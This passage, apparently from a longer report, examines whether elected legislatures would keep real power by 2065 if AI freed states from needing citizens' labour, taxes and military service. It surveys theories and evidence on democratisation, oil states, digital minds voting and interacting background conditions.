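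Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this idea to AI. They start from the industrial period, when factory work strengthened society relative to the state by making mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democratic states adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. AI could shift the balance between state and society again, in either direction.

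A state could use AI to enforce every rule it has. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which could roll through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. Police mostly ignore people who do this, but the American road safety regulator could see what the software did, and in 2022 Tesla had to recall it. If AI made people's behaviour as easy to monitor as the software's, the state could punish offences it now overlooks, and protest would become much riskier.

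Private groups could also use AI against the state. They might build financial structures too complicated for a tax office to follow, invent convincing false identities, or generate more activity than regulators can track. An elected legislature might still pass laws, but the state would be unable to enforce them.

If states stopped needing their citizens and nothing else changed, society would lose power and the corridor argument would predict despotism. Widely available AI might offset that loss or even give society more power than it had before. The argument is consistent with either outcome, and nobody has measured how wide the corridor is or where a given country stands in it. It is therefore more useful for identifying what to watch than for estimating a probability. The main thing to watch is whether governments or everyone else get the most useful systems first.

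### Information and transaction costs

Some economists explain institutions by transaction costs, which are the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that they keep their word. Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because it is often cheaper to employ people than to negotiate a contract for every task. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people, whereas prices summarise much of it automatically. Douglass North treated institutions in general as rules that reduce the cost and risk of dealing with strangers.

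The same reasoning can explain governments. People who live near a factory could in principle negotiate with its owners over smoke, but there are too many of them, so it is easier for a government to tax the pollution. The government then needs to know what people want. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as ways of compressing a complicated society into something people can act on. On this view, an election reduces the opinions of millions of people to a count of seats. This loses nearly all the detail, but for a long time there was no better way to combine opinions on that scale.

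According to this explanation, elections are at risk because AI could lower transaction costs by making it much easier to find out what people want, strike deals and monitor compliance. The explanation does not depend on whether states need workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If AI took over all three roles but did not change transaction costs, elections would be as useful as before.

Samuel Hammond, an economist and one of Bullock's co-authors on the paper, worked through this possibility earlier in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He calls liberal democracy the by-product of a "contingent technological equilibrium" that AI will almost certainly change. As evidence that monitoring costs matter, he cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and the telegraph reached new areas, politicians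 could monitor distant officials more closely, and the federal bureaucracy grew.

Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies will adopt it much faster than governments and because constitutional rights restrict officials more than they restrict companies. For example, if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the American police still could not force a suspect to take the test, but an employer might secretly run it on a recording of a job interview. Private actors, rather than governments, would therefore do the most intrusive monitoring and gain the control that comes with it.

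In a later part of the series, Hammond describes what might follow if the American government barely adapted. He uses Uber as a small-scale precedent. In about five years, taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from roughly 90 per cent to 10 per cent, and control of the market passed from a public commission to companies with their own rating systems. He imagines the same shift in courts, schools and policing. In his scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts in the early 2030s, so companies turn to private arbitration. Tax revenue falls as income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's finances harder to audit. After 2040, countries divide into police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with highly digital governments like Estonia's. America avoids complete failure only through a patchwork of small jurisdictions,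 some run as company towns.

Hammond calls this "informed speculation", and it is a scenario in the sense used earlier, although he attaches dates to it. Elections could continue and Congress could keep meeting while private providers made most of the decisions that affected people's lives.

Hammond and Kulveit both expect elected legislatures to lose power, but they disagree about what happens to the state. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government so rich in AI revenue that it can ignore its citizens, while Hammond describes one too poor and slow to control the country. Much of the disagreement depends on whether governments will be able to tax AI companies, which transaction costs alone do not determine. A few large data centres are hard to hide, which supports Kulveit's prediction, but companies can easily move profits between countries and partnerships, which supports Hammond's.

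These explanations also don't settle whether the change would be bad. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI could remove one of the chief justifications for central government, which is that millions of people can't easily discover one another's preferences, negotiate and enforce the result. People could then solve many shared problems by bargaining directly, with less need to elect someone to decide for them. Someone who thinks AI could gather the knowledge that Hayek said central planners lacked could use the same theory to predict more central planning. The Knight essay is sceptical of all such sweeping predictions. It treats AI models as another lossy summary of society, good at common cases and poor at rare ones, and predicts a messy mixture of AI and existing institutions.

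### Imitation of a proper state

In one explanation from sociology, elections need not be useful to anyone in particular. In a 1997 article, John Meyer and three colleagues asked why countries with very different economies and histories have such similar constitutions, ministries and school systems. They imagined explorers discovering an unknown society on a remote island. They suggested that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, official statistics and citizens' rights, whether or not these suited the island. International organisations, foreign advisers and educated locals would all have the same idea of what a proper country looks like.

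Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described in 1983 how this kind of copying works among organisations. Some adopt a form because others they depend on insist on it, as a lender might insist on elections. Some copy a successful neighbour because they are unsure what else to do. Others become alike because the people who run them trained in the same profession and learned the same standards.

A state that copies an institution for appearances may give it little power. This would explain why so many autocracies hold elections, including 57 of the 92 that Nord and colleagues counted at the end of 2025. Their rulers want their countries to look like normal modern states without the risk of losing office.

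If governments adopted universal suffrage mainly because other countries had it, and not because they needed workers, they would have no reason to drop it when they stopped needing workers. This explanation predicts that nearly every country will still hold elections in 2065, and that elections will matter a great deal in some countries and very little in others, as they do now.

That could change quickly if the model changed. Suppose the most admired country of the 2040s replaced its legislature with AI delegates and prospered. Others might copy it within a few years, including countries that AI had hardly affected, because governments imitate most when they are uncertain. Hammond calls one of his three groups "the Estonia model", which shows how easily a single country can become the standard. A forecaster relying on this explanation would pay less attention to each country's tax revenue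 and more to which countries other governments admire. That is hard to predict decades ahead. In 1900 few people would have guessed that the Soviet model would have much prestige by 1950 and little by 2000.

### Rising wealth and changing values

The most hopeful explanation is that wealth leads to democracy. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer countries were more likely to be democracies. He argued that wealth brings education, a larger middle class and less desperate politics, because losing an election matters less to people who aren't at risk of going hungry. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel later put more emphasis on values. In their account, people who grow up feeling secure worry less about survival and care more about making their own choices. Eventually they want to choose their government too, and rulers find it hard to refuse them.

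If AI makes most people richer, elections should survive and become more powerful, and some autocracies should become democracies. People would also have more time for politics. This is the only one of the five explanations under which voters could end up with more power than before once the state no longer needs its citizens.

The forecast assumes that the money reaches households. Most households have shared in economic growth mainly through wages, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which people cannot afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. That would make people less secure and, on this explanation, less interested in democracy and more willing to accept a strong leader.

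Even if everyone became rich, the changes that accompanied wealth in the past might not follow, because it is unclear whether wealth itself caused them. People in rich countries also spent longer at school and took jobs in which they had to think for themselves, and Inglehart and Welzel thought both mattered. Someone living comfortably on a state payment in 2065 might have the wealth without the schooling or the job. Keynes made a similar leap when he correctly predicted how much wealth would grow but wrongly deduced from that how people would want to live.

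The explanation also does little to show how people get what they want. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on Acemoglu's work, contrasts Lipset's view that growth leads directly to democracy with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the outcome depends on inequality and existing institutions. Hammond points out that American foreign policymakers long relied on something like Lipset's view, expecting trade and the internet to push autocracies towards democracy. China's leaders watched the internet-assisted revolts in Cairo and Tunis and tightened their controls instead. People who want elections may be unable to get them if their rulers have better tools and don't need their cooperation.

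### The forecasts side by side

The table shows what each explanation implies if states no longer need most citizens' labour, taxes or military service. The narrow corridor has its own row because its forecast differs from that of the simpler model of revolt.

| Explanation | Do elections survive in form? | Do they keep their power? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over taxes and soldiers | Probably | No, or only for those who pay the tax | Citizens own much of the AI and pay tax on it, or the state needs something else from them |
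| Threat of revolt | Yes where abolishing them is costly, but few new countries adopt them | Less, if machines can put down unrest | Repression stays expensive, or job losses make people desperate enough to revolt anyway |
| Narrow corridor | Possibly | No, if either the state or private groups become much stronger | Both sides gain similar abilities at about the same time |
| Transaction costs | Probably, though for a state that does less | Less, as decisions move to private providers | Governments adopt AI as fast as companies do |
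| Imitation | Yes, nearly everywhere | As unevenly as now | An admired country drops elections and prospers |
| Wealth and values | Yes, and they spread | Yes, and it may grow | The gains do not reach most people, or security without work does not have the same effect |

The explanations agree much more in the second column than in the third. For different reasons, none of them gives governments a strong motive to abolish elections soon after they stop needing their citizens. A forecaster today could therefore be fairly confident that most large countries will still hold elections in 2065, but much less confident that the winners will hold real power. The agreement is only a modest reason for confidence, because all five explanations could be missing the same thing, and agreement can't replace a record of accurate predictions.

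Scholars have been unable to choose between the explanations mainly because the conditions they emphasise changed together. Sweden is a good example. It introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle". Acemoglu and Robinson stress the strikes before the reform of 1909 and the protests of November 1918, which conservatives saw as a revolutionary threat. By then the telegraph and railways had made a large administration practical, Russia and Germany had just had revolutions, and Swedes were much richer than their grandparents. A supporter of any of the five explanations could use it to explain convincingly why Sweden became a democracy when it did.

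Acemoglu and Robinson argue that new ideas were not enough to bring about democracy. Educated Europeans had read Rousseau and Thomas Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany took until after the First World War to become full democracies. The timing fits industrialisation, inequality and unrest much better. But industrialisation also brought higher incomes, bigger tax revenues, mass armies and cheaper communication, so the timing fits most of the other explanations too.

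Explanations that fit the past equally well can give very different forecasts for AI. Suppose that a legislature's power might depend on two conditions, the state's need for taxpayers and the wealth of its people, each measured from 0 to 1, and that the two have always been equal. One scholar thinks only the need for taxpayers matters, another thinks only wealth matters, and a third gives them equal weight. All three explanations fit the historical record equally well. If AI then cuts the need for taxpayers to 0 and leaves wealth at 1, the first scholar will forecast a power of 0, the second a power of 1 and the third a power of 0.5. More data from the period when the two conditions were equal would not show who was right.

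The conditions have sometimes occurred separately. Oil states, for example, became rich without needing to tax their people much, so they offer at least a partial test of whether wealth or taxation matters more. But no state has yet been able to do without its citizens' labour, taxes and military service all at once.

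## How well the explanations have been tested

Scholars have tried for decades to find out which of these explanations is right, and their main problem is having too few cases. The world has about two hundred countries, and they seldom change their form of government. Even on a generous count, countries became markedly more democratic only about 270 times between 1800 and 2015, or little more than once a year worldwide.

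These cases also influence one another. When a revolt in Paris overthrew King Louis-Philippe in 1848, people elsewhere in Europe took to the streets expecting the same result. Similarly, a researcher who counts the revolutions of 1989 as half a dozen separate tests of a theory may have only one. Researchers also can't assign conscription or oil to countries at random, as doctors can assign a drug to patients, so the countries that have them differ from the rest in many other ways.

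Governments also mostly follow a very small number of templates, as Karnofsky (2022) observes in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*. He lists alternatives that he believes almost no state uses. One is to pick a thousand citizens at random, give them several months to study the candidates, and let only them choose the president. Another is to give each representative control of an equal share of the budget, so that a party with 20 per cent of the votes would decide 20 per cent of the spending.

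Karnofsky knew of little research on such designs apart from work on voting methods, so he asked his blog's readers what he had missed. They suggested Elinor Ostrom's economics, experiments by cryptocurrency groups and Taiwan's online consultations. Two readers who work on new forms of governance said they knew of little or no research comparing how well different models perform. This informal request may have missed relevant studies, and Karnofsky deliberately set aside the large literature comparing existing systems. But if AI delegates replaced parliaments, forecasters would have no earlier example of a country governed that way to study.

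### Millions of regressions

Researchers usually test a proposed cause of democracy with a regression, which estimates how closely two things go together when other things are equal. The result depends on which other things they include. For example, mostly Muslim countries have been less likely to become democracies, but many of them export oil. *Extreme Bounds of Democracy* (Gassebner, Lamla and Vreeland, 2013) found that the oil producers accounted for all of this pattern.

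Researchers have no agreed theory of which factors to include when they test for the causes of democracy. Oberdabernig and colleagues (2018) point out that anyone who picks one combination of factors and ignores the rest will overestimate how precise the answer is. To avoid this problem, Gassebner and his co-authors took 59 proposed causes of democracy and ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of them, using data from 165 countries between 1976 and 2002. They wanted to see which factors mattered regardless of what else was included.

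Gassebner and colleagues found three main predictors of a change to democracy: slow economic growth, earlier changes of regime, and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They found two predictors of democracy's survival: high income per person and few earlier changes of regime. A country that has switched before is apparently more likely to switch again, in either direction. This helps set a base rate but doesn't explain why countries switch.

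In 2020 another team published a larger test, covering 67 factors in 171 countries from 1960 to 2015. The team used four definitions of democracy and counted a factor as robust only if it held up under all four. Twenty factors were robust for the emergence of democracy, but only three were for its survival: income per person, low corruption and impartial public administration.

At the usual standard of statistical significance, about three out of 67 irrelevant factors would pass a single test by luck, so luck could explain three passes but probably not twenty. The income result is probably not due to luck either, because income passed under four definitions, which is harder than passing once, and also came top in the earlier test. Even so, researchers have learned much less about why democracies last than about why they begin, partly because few have broken down. For countries that already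 have powerful legislatures, the question for 2065 is whether those legislatures will last.

Slow growth was one of the best predictors in the first test, but it failed under two of the four definitions in the second. Its effect was large during the Cold War and disappeared after 1990. Either the first result was partly an accident of the years chosen, or the world changed in a way that made slow growth stop being a useful predictor.

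### Whether wealth causes democracy

By the mid-1990s most political scientists accepted Lipset's observation that richer countries are more likely to be democracies. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued that his followers had misread it. In their data, higher income helped existing democracies survive but did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies. Countries might become democratic at any level of income, for various reasons, and the poor ones would then tend to relapse into dictatorship. After some decades most rich countries would be democracies, even if wealth had not made any of them democratic.

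Acemoglu and Robinson, with Simon Johnson and Pierre Yared, raised a more basic doubt in 2008. They compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries, and the link between income and democracy disappeared. Sweden is richer and more democratic than Egypt, perhaps because something that happened centuries ago set the two on different paths. In that case, making Egypt richer would not make it more democratic.

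Other researchers again found a link between income and democracy when they used longer records or different statistical methods. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes had already suggested that oil obscured the link, because it makes dictatorships rich without making them democratic. In *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (2012), Treisman argued that both sides had studied the wrong time span. In the short run, growth helps a ruler stay in office. The benefit to democracy usually comes 10 to 20 years later, after that ruler has gone, so a study that measures only one year ahead won't detect it.

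The larger of the two big tests was inconclusive. Over the whole period, income predicted the emergence of democracy under one of the four definitions but not reliably under the other three. The link was positive during the Cold War and, under three of the definitions, negative afterwards. When the researchers separated changes within countries from differences between them, they found a positive effect within countries, roughly the opposite of what Acemoglu and his co-authors had reported.

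One possible reason that growth has done less for democracy since the Cold War is that it used to create large working and middle classes who demanded political rights, whereas automation and digital technology now let a small elite collect much of the new wealth. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, AI-driven growth might do even less for democracy.

There is much more agreement that rich democracies are less likely to break down than poor ones. In the larger test, a democracy with income one standard deviation higher (a common measure of spread) had about 1.7 times the odds of surviving the next year. Suppose a democracy has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year, so its odds of surviving are 49 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.7 gives about 83 to 1, which cuts the yearly risk to 1.2 per cent. Its chance of surviving all 39 years from 2026 to 2065 would rise from 45 to 63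 per cent.

This finding rests mainly on comparisons between countries. It is not clear that a given democracy becomes safer as it gets richer, which someone would need to know to predict how an AI boom would affect France or India.

### Democracy by mistake

Some of the best-known explanations assume that rulers shared power because it was in their interest. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) checked this against the historical record. He used eight definitions of democratisation to identify 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015. He dropped 46 in which he could find no democratic reform and summarised each of the other 270 from histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables. He then rated whether each of five theories of deliberate choice fitted the case, and whether the ruler's mistakes had contributed, on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes".

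Treisman defines a mistake as choosing an option with a lower expected payoff than another that was feasible at the time. This includes sensible decisions based on false information, but not reasonable gambles that fail or decisions to give up power to avoid bloodshed. In 1982 General Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands because he thought a British military response "absolutely improbable", and defeat brought down his government. Louis-Philippe's last prime minister begged him to add 50,000 or 100,000 voters to the rolls. The king refused because the change would have ended his majority, and he later lost the throne.

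| How democracy came about | Share of cases, by definition used | Average |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mistake by the ruler probably contributed | 67–85% | 74% |
| The ruler introduced reforms without a clear mistake | 14–31% | 23% |
| Others overthrew the ruler, who had made no clear mistake | 1–6% | 3% |

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote as a believable promise to share wealth. Their theory probably fitted only about 5 per cent of democratisations. Popular unrest came before at least three quarters of them, so counting unrest alone as a fit would have made the theory look very successful. But often the crowd overthrew the ruler before he could promise anything, or was angry about a lost war or a rigged election. Treisman thinks Sweden in 1917–19 is one of the few cases that probably fit. The theory that rulers gave people the vote to get them to fight also fitted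 about 5 per cent of cases.

These figures are stronger evidence against some theories than others. Treisman looked at what set off each change, but a state's dependence on taxpayers and soldiers might work slowly, making democracy possible long before anyone introduces it. He accepts that such conditions help determine what happens after a ruler makes a mistake.

Mistakes are also easy to spot in hindsight, and few rulers would have made none of the ten kinds that Treisman looked for. He did almost all the coding himself, although an assistant who independently coded 14 of the cases found mistakes in the same 12 as he did. About two thirds of the rulers who made mistakes made more than one, so the result doesn't depend on a few doubtful judgements. A more serious limitation is that the sample includes only cases in which democracy emerged. Many autocrats blunder and stay in power, and without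 counting them nobody can say how much a blunder raises the chance of democracy. Treisman makes no general causal claim for this reason.

Even with these limits, the study is evidence against forecasting from interests alone. In 1970 the rulers of Spain, Argentina and the Soviet Union all wanted to keep power and had armies and police to help them. A forecaster who knew only this would have wrongly predicted that all three countries would be dictatorships in 1995. Many arguments about AI use the same reasoning to conclude that rulers will stop sharing power with their citizens once they no longer need them. Even if rulers do come to want this, they may not manage to do it.

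Leaders' mistakes can also harm democracy. Treisman notes that misjudgements by elected leaders contributed to the collapse of democracies between the world wars. AI might also change how often autocrats make mistakes. Treisman attributes many of their errors to poor information, since frightened people do not tell pollsters what they think. A ruler with good AI surveillance might foresee that he would lose a referendum and decide not to call it.

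### Oil states

Governments funded by oil revenue are the closest historical test of what happens when a state does not need its citizens' taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He examined three possible reasons: that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, that it pays for security forces, and that it makes countries rich without the social changes that usually accompany growth.

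Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries do not come to rely on oil at random. Bad government may cause dependence on oil, rather than result from it, because a badly governed country fails to develop other industries. Using data from as far back as 1800, they followed countries over time and found that increases in reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic. In many versions of the analysis, the increases seemed to make countries more democratic. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, only eight showed the pattern that Ross's theory predicts.

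In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Before about 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After that, the other countries democratised at more than twice the rate of the oil producers and five times the rate of those with the most oil per person.

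Andersen and Ross think the reason is that governments started to receive the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. Most of Haber and Menaldo's data come from earlier years, including six decades in which no country produced oil.

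Andersen and Ross also criticise the country-by-country comparison. Oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further in that direction. The oil states' small gain therefore does not show that oil does no harm.

Andersen and Ross are convincing about the difference between the two periods but less certain about its cause. They admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was responsible, because the data on it are too poor. Ross was also defending his own earlier result. The estimated effect is modest and depends on the year chosen to divide the periods. Extra oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the dividing year was 1980, and by 4.7 points if it was 1984.

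Oil's political effects also differ from place to place. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that sudden resource income had no effect on the political system of existing democracies. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it may do more to keep dictatorships in place than to destroy elected legislatures.

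However, oil states still need people to run ministries, guard palaces and fight. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates depend least on their own citizens, because foreigners do most of the work there, yet both introduced conscription for male citizens in 2014. In Treisman's sample, rulers' most common mistake was to alienate the army or the security services, which contributed to about a quarter of democratisations. A ruler with machine soldiers could not alienate them in the same way, so the record of oil states may understate how secure such a ruler would be.

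The comparison also depends on who collects the profits from AI. If they go mostly to companies that governments struggle to tax, states will resemble oil-producing countries before nationalisation. There will be a rich industry on their territory (or someone else's), but they will still need to tax ordinary people. Hammond expects something like this, while Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to get the money. The history of oil suggests that who collects the profits can change within a decade.

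The case of oil and democracy also shows that a long record may help little. A careful researcher in 1970, with every available year of data, would have found no sign that oil hindered democracy. A forecast based on that finding would have held for about ten years and then failed. Andersen and Ross warn that most research on democratisation assumes its causes stay the same over time. Transformative AI is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

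### One hypothesis and 73 teams

Scholars who disagree about oil or income have usually used different data or asked slightly different questions. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) examined whether researchers agree once those differences are removed. They gave 73 teams, 161 researchers in all, the same international survey data and asked them to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies.

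The answers ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, such as how it designed its statistical tests, and tried to explain the differences with them. More than 95 per cent of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. This variation seems to have come from many small choices that looked reasonable to the people making them.

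The estimates may disagree because immigration has little effect on support for social policy, or because the survey data are too weak to reveal one. In either case, small choices in the analysis could push an estimate above or below zero. A large effect would probably have produced more agreement, so the disagreement is less damning than it sounds. But the effects that matter for forecasting governments are also often small or hard to isolate, and the data on regime change are thinner than those from a big international survey. Even a careful new study of, say, automation and voting rights should therefore change a forecast only slightly on its own.

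### What has held up

People can disagree about causes and still know a good deal about what tends to happen. Gassebner and colleagues complained of "many stories of democracy but little consensus", yet their study and the larger one that followed agree on some points, and several other patterns survived the larger test under all four definitions of democracy:

- Rich democracies break down less often than poor ones.
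- Dictatorships with democratic neighbours are more likely to become democracies.
- Non-violent mass campaigns make democratisation more likely.
- Autocrats who have already ruled for a long time are less likely to give way to democracy.
- Dictatorships with a lot of oil or other resource wealth are less likely to become democracies, although Andersen and Ross's work suggests that this has been true of oil only since about 1980.
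- Democracies with impartial, uncorrupt officials tend to last longer.

These are correlations, and some of the causation may run in the opposite direction. Democracy may produce honest officials as well as result from them. The direction hardly matters for a forecast of the next five or ten years. An insurer can set about the right prices for young drivers without knowing whether inexperience or recklessness causes their accidents, but it will need to know the cause once cars start to drive themselves.

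A forecaster looking ahead to 2065 has the same problem, though it is worse for some patterns than for others. Democratic neighbours may influence a country through example, pressure and shared ideas. None of these obviously depends on a state's need for workers or soldiers, so the influence has a fair chance of continuing. It is less safe to assume that mass campaigns will keep succeeding, since protesters have often won because soldiers refused to fire on them, and machines used in place of soldiers might fire.

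## When many background conditions change together

Transformative AI might change many background conditions within the same few decades, and the effect of losing one may depend on which others have already gone. For example, AI could remove the possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire. If nothing else changed, a forecaster could estimate how machine soldiers would affect elected government by comparing armies that obeyed with armies that mutinied.

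### Ten background conditions

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) makes tentative claims about how institutions would need to change if software could think, work and multiply. Many of these claims involve a fact about humans that present laws depend on. The table lists several of these facts along with others, such as the state's need for taxpayers.

| Background condition | What rests on it | How AI could change it |
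|---|---|---|
| Human work produces most taxable income | Income tax and the public services it pays for | Income moves from wages to the owners of AI |
| Soldiers and police can refuse orders | Civilian rule and limits on repression | Machines do the fighting and policing |
| Each body has one mind | One person, one vote | Software minds multiply by copying |
| A new adult takes about twenty years to raise | Universal welfare payments | New digital minds are adults from the first day |
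| Leaders and judges grow old and die | Succession, and the appointment of judges for life | People live much longer, or software holds office |
| Watching everyone costs too much | Privacy and organised opposition | AI reads and listens to everything |
| People make decisions at human speed | Parliamentary debate, court appeals and diplomacy | Crises develop faster than people can meet |
| Nobody can prove that they will keep a promise | Constitutions, courts and treaties | Software enforces agreements automatically |
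| Offenders fear punishment | Criminal law | Some AI agents do not care what happens to them |
| Large groups struggle to act as one | Competition law and limits on campaign spending | Thousands of copies pursue a single aim |

Some of these changes have begun and others may never happen. AI already makes surveillance cheaper, but few people would accept any existing software as a fellow citizen. Other changes are possible too. Bostrom and Shulman worry, for example, about AI so persuasive that it could change almost anyone's mind, which would undermine elections in a different way.

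MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "filled with far more risks". If technology accelerated and nothing else did, people would be in much the same position as if they were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. In the year a parliament needs to pass a law, technology would advance as much as it used to in ten years, so the law would regulate outdated technology. The parliament could keep up by letting ministers or AI systems decide, but it would lose much of its power.

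Much of government exists to make promises believable. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two distrustful parties could build together to enforce an agreement. This would fail if one side could hide a flaw from the other, so they suggest that the less skilled side design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it. One theory holds that elites extended the vote because poor people did not believe promises of money. A working treaty bot would remove that reason, because it would pay out every year whatever the elite later wanted. The elite could then buy peace without holding an election. Treaty bots could also protect an elected parliament by enforcing a constitution that no general could suspend.

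### Votes for copies

A digital mind is software with enough of a person's qualities, such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, that people might think it has interests of its own. If the law treated digital minds as citizens, they could soon outvote humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is easy to copy exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as a human population would in centuries. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every month, they would outnumber an electorate of 50 million after 26 months. Under one person, one vote, they could then rewrite the laws on tax, welfare and property.

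Candidates might also find it cheaper to create digital voters than to persuade existing ones. If each copy of a digital mind could vote and cost $10 to run on polling day, a million votes would cost $10 million. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change its voting rule or regulate the creation of minds.

To find a fair rule, Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could multiply like this. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to put down enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, they would probably change constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". Someone who made 99 copies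 might have to share one vote with them, with each person casting a hundredth.

If a hundred copies of a person share one vote, that seems fair on the first day, when they agree about everything. After twenty years apart, they might have different jobs, friends and politics, and a hundredth of a vote each would seem much less fair. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post about democracy in a world of copied people, pointed out that giving every copy a full vote would require severe legal limits on copying, although anyone rich enough to run copies would probably want them. The commenter thought the alternative was that a huge majority of the population would be copies without the vote.

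A government could reserve the vote for biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom think this needs a careful defence, because people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. They accept that a state might still treat beings of equal status differently, for example by limiting the political power of mass-produced copies. They also consider designing most digital minds to support human rights and property. This might protect humans, but elections would serve little purpose if manufacturers had chosen the voters' opinions.

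A returning officer would also have to decide what counts as one voter. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) notes that a single model on one cluster of chips might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people. He counts a hundred individuals, because that is how many the users deal with, though someone counting models would get one. He defines digital minds by their outward traits and leaves open whether they are conscious. By that definition, there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but his range of plausible totals spans several orders of magnitude.

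Fast copying would also strain welfare payments. If a state pays 50 million people $1,000 a month each, and 950 million digital minds gain an equal claim, the same budget provides $50 a month each. That might be enough to run a digital mind, but not to feed a person. Shulman and Bostrom argue that paying according to need would leave humans worse off still, because the money that keeps one person alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year.

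This depends on people accepting that software can have interests, and many do not. No large country seems likely to give software the vote soon. But copies could reduce the influence of human voters without any change in the law, because governments also listen to petitions, public consultations and letters to representatives, and officials may be unable to tell which come from people.

### Why the effects do not add up

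Estimating the effect of each change separately and adding the results works only if the changes don't alter each other's effects.

Suppose 100,000 people defy a ban on protest. With ordinary surveillance the police can identify 2,000 of them, and with ordinary staffing they can arrest 2,000. AI could raise either limit to 100,000. But the police can arrest only people they have identified, so raising one limit alone would leave the maximum number of arrests at 2,000, while raising both would increase it to 100,000.

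| | Human police | Automated police |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly surveillance** | 2,000 arrests | 2,000 arrests |
| **Cheap surveillance** | 2,000 arrests | 100,000 arrests |

Someone who studied a country with cheap surveillance and human police would find no extra arrests, and neither would someone who studied a country with automated police and costly surveillance. Adding the two results gives a forecast of no change for a country with both cheap surveillance and automated police, but that country would make 98,000 more arrests. In practice, cheap surveillance would do some damage by itself, because a government with few officers could use it to arrest the 2,000 organisers instead of 2,000 ordinary marchers. It would do far more damage if the state also had the means to act on what it learned.

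One change can reverse the effect of another. For example, whether machine soldiers would help or harm a legislature depends partly on how well anyone can verify what the machines will do. If nobody can, replacing human soldiers removes a check on the ruler. But if parliament, the courts and the opposition could all verify that the machines would refuse an unlawful order, the machines might be a stronger check than people, who can be frightened or greedy. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise any autonomous military or security force, to guard against coups.

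Ten yes-or-no conditions give 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 1,024 possible combinations (2¹⁰). V-Dem's 179 countries and territories would cover fewer than a fifth of these combinations even if each had a different one, but nearly all of them share one combination, in which every condition still holds. Partial exceptions include oil states that hardly tax wages.

The full count of combinations exaggerates the difficulty, because many combinations are unlikely and the conditions in many pairs probably have little effect on each other. If only single conditions and pairs mattered, a forecaster would need 56 numbers: a starting point, ten separate effects and 45 adjustments for pairs. Those would still be hard to estimate, given that researchers have tested about 60 possible causes of democracy and agreed on only a few.

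### Chances that all ten last

The probability that the conditions themselves will last is just as sensitive to how they are connected. Suppose that each of the ten has an 80 per cent chance of lasting until 2065. This figure and the others below are only illustrations. The chance that all ten last could be:

- 11 per cent if the conditions are independent, because 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.107
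- 80 per cent if they all stand or fall together
- 42 per cent if there is a 70 per cent chance of a mild world, where each condition has a 95 per cent chance of lasting, and a 30 per cent chance of a drastic one, where each has a 45 per cent chance

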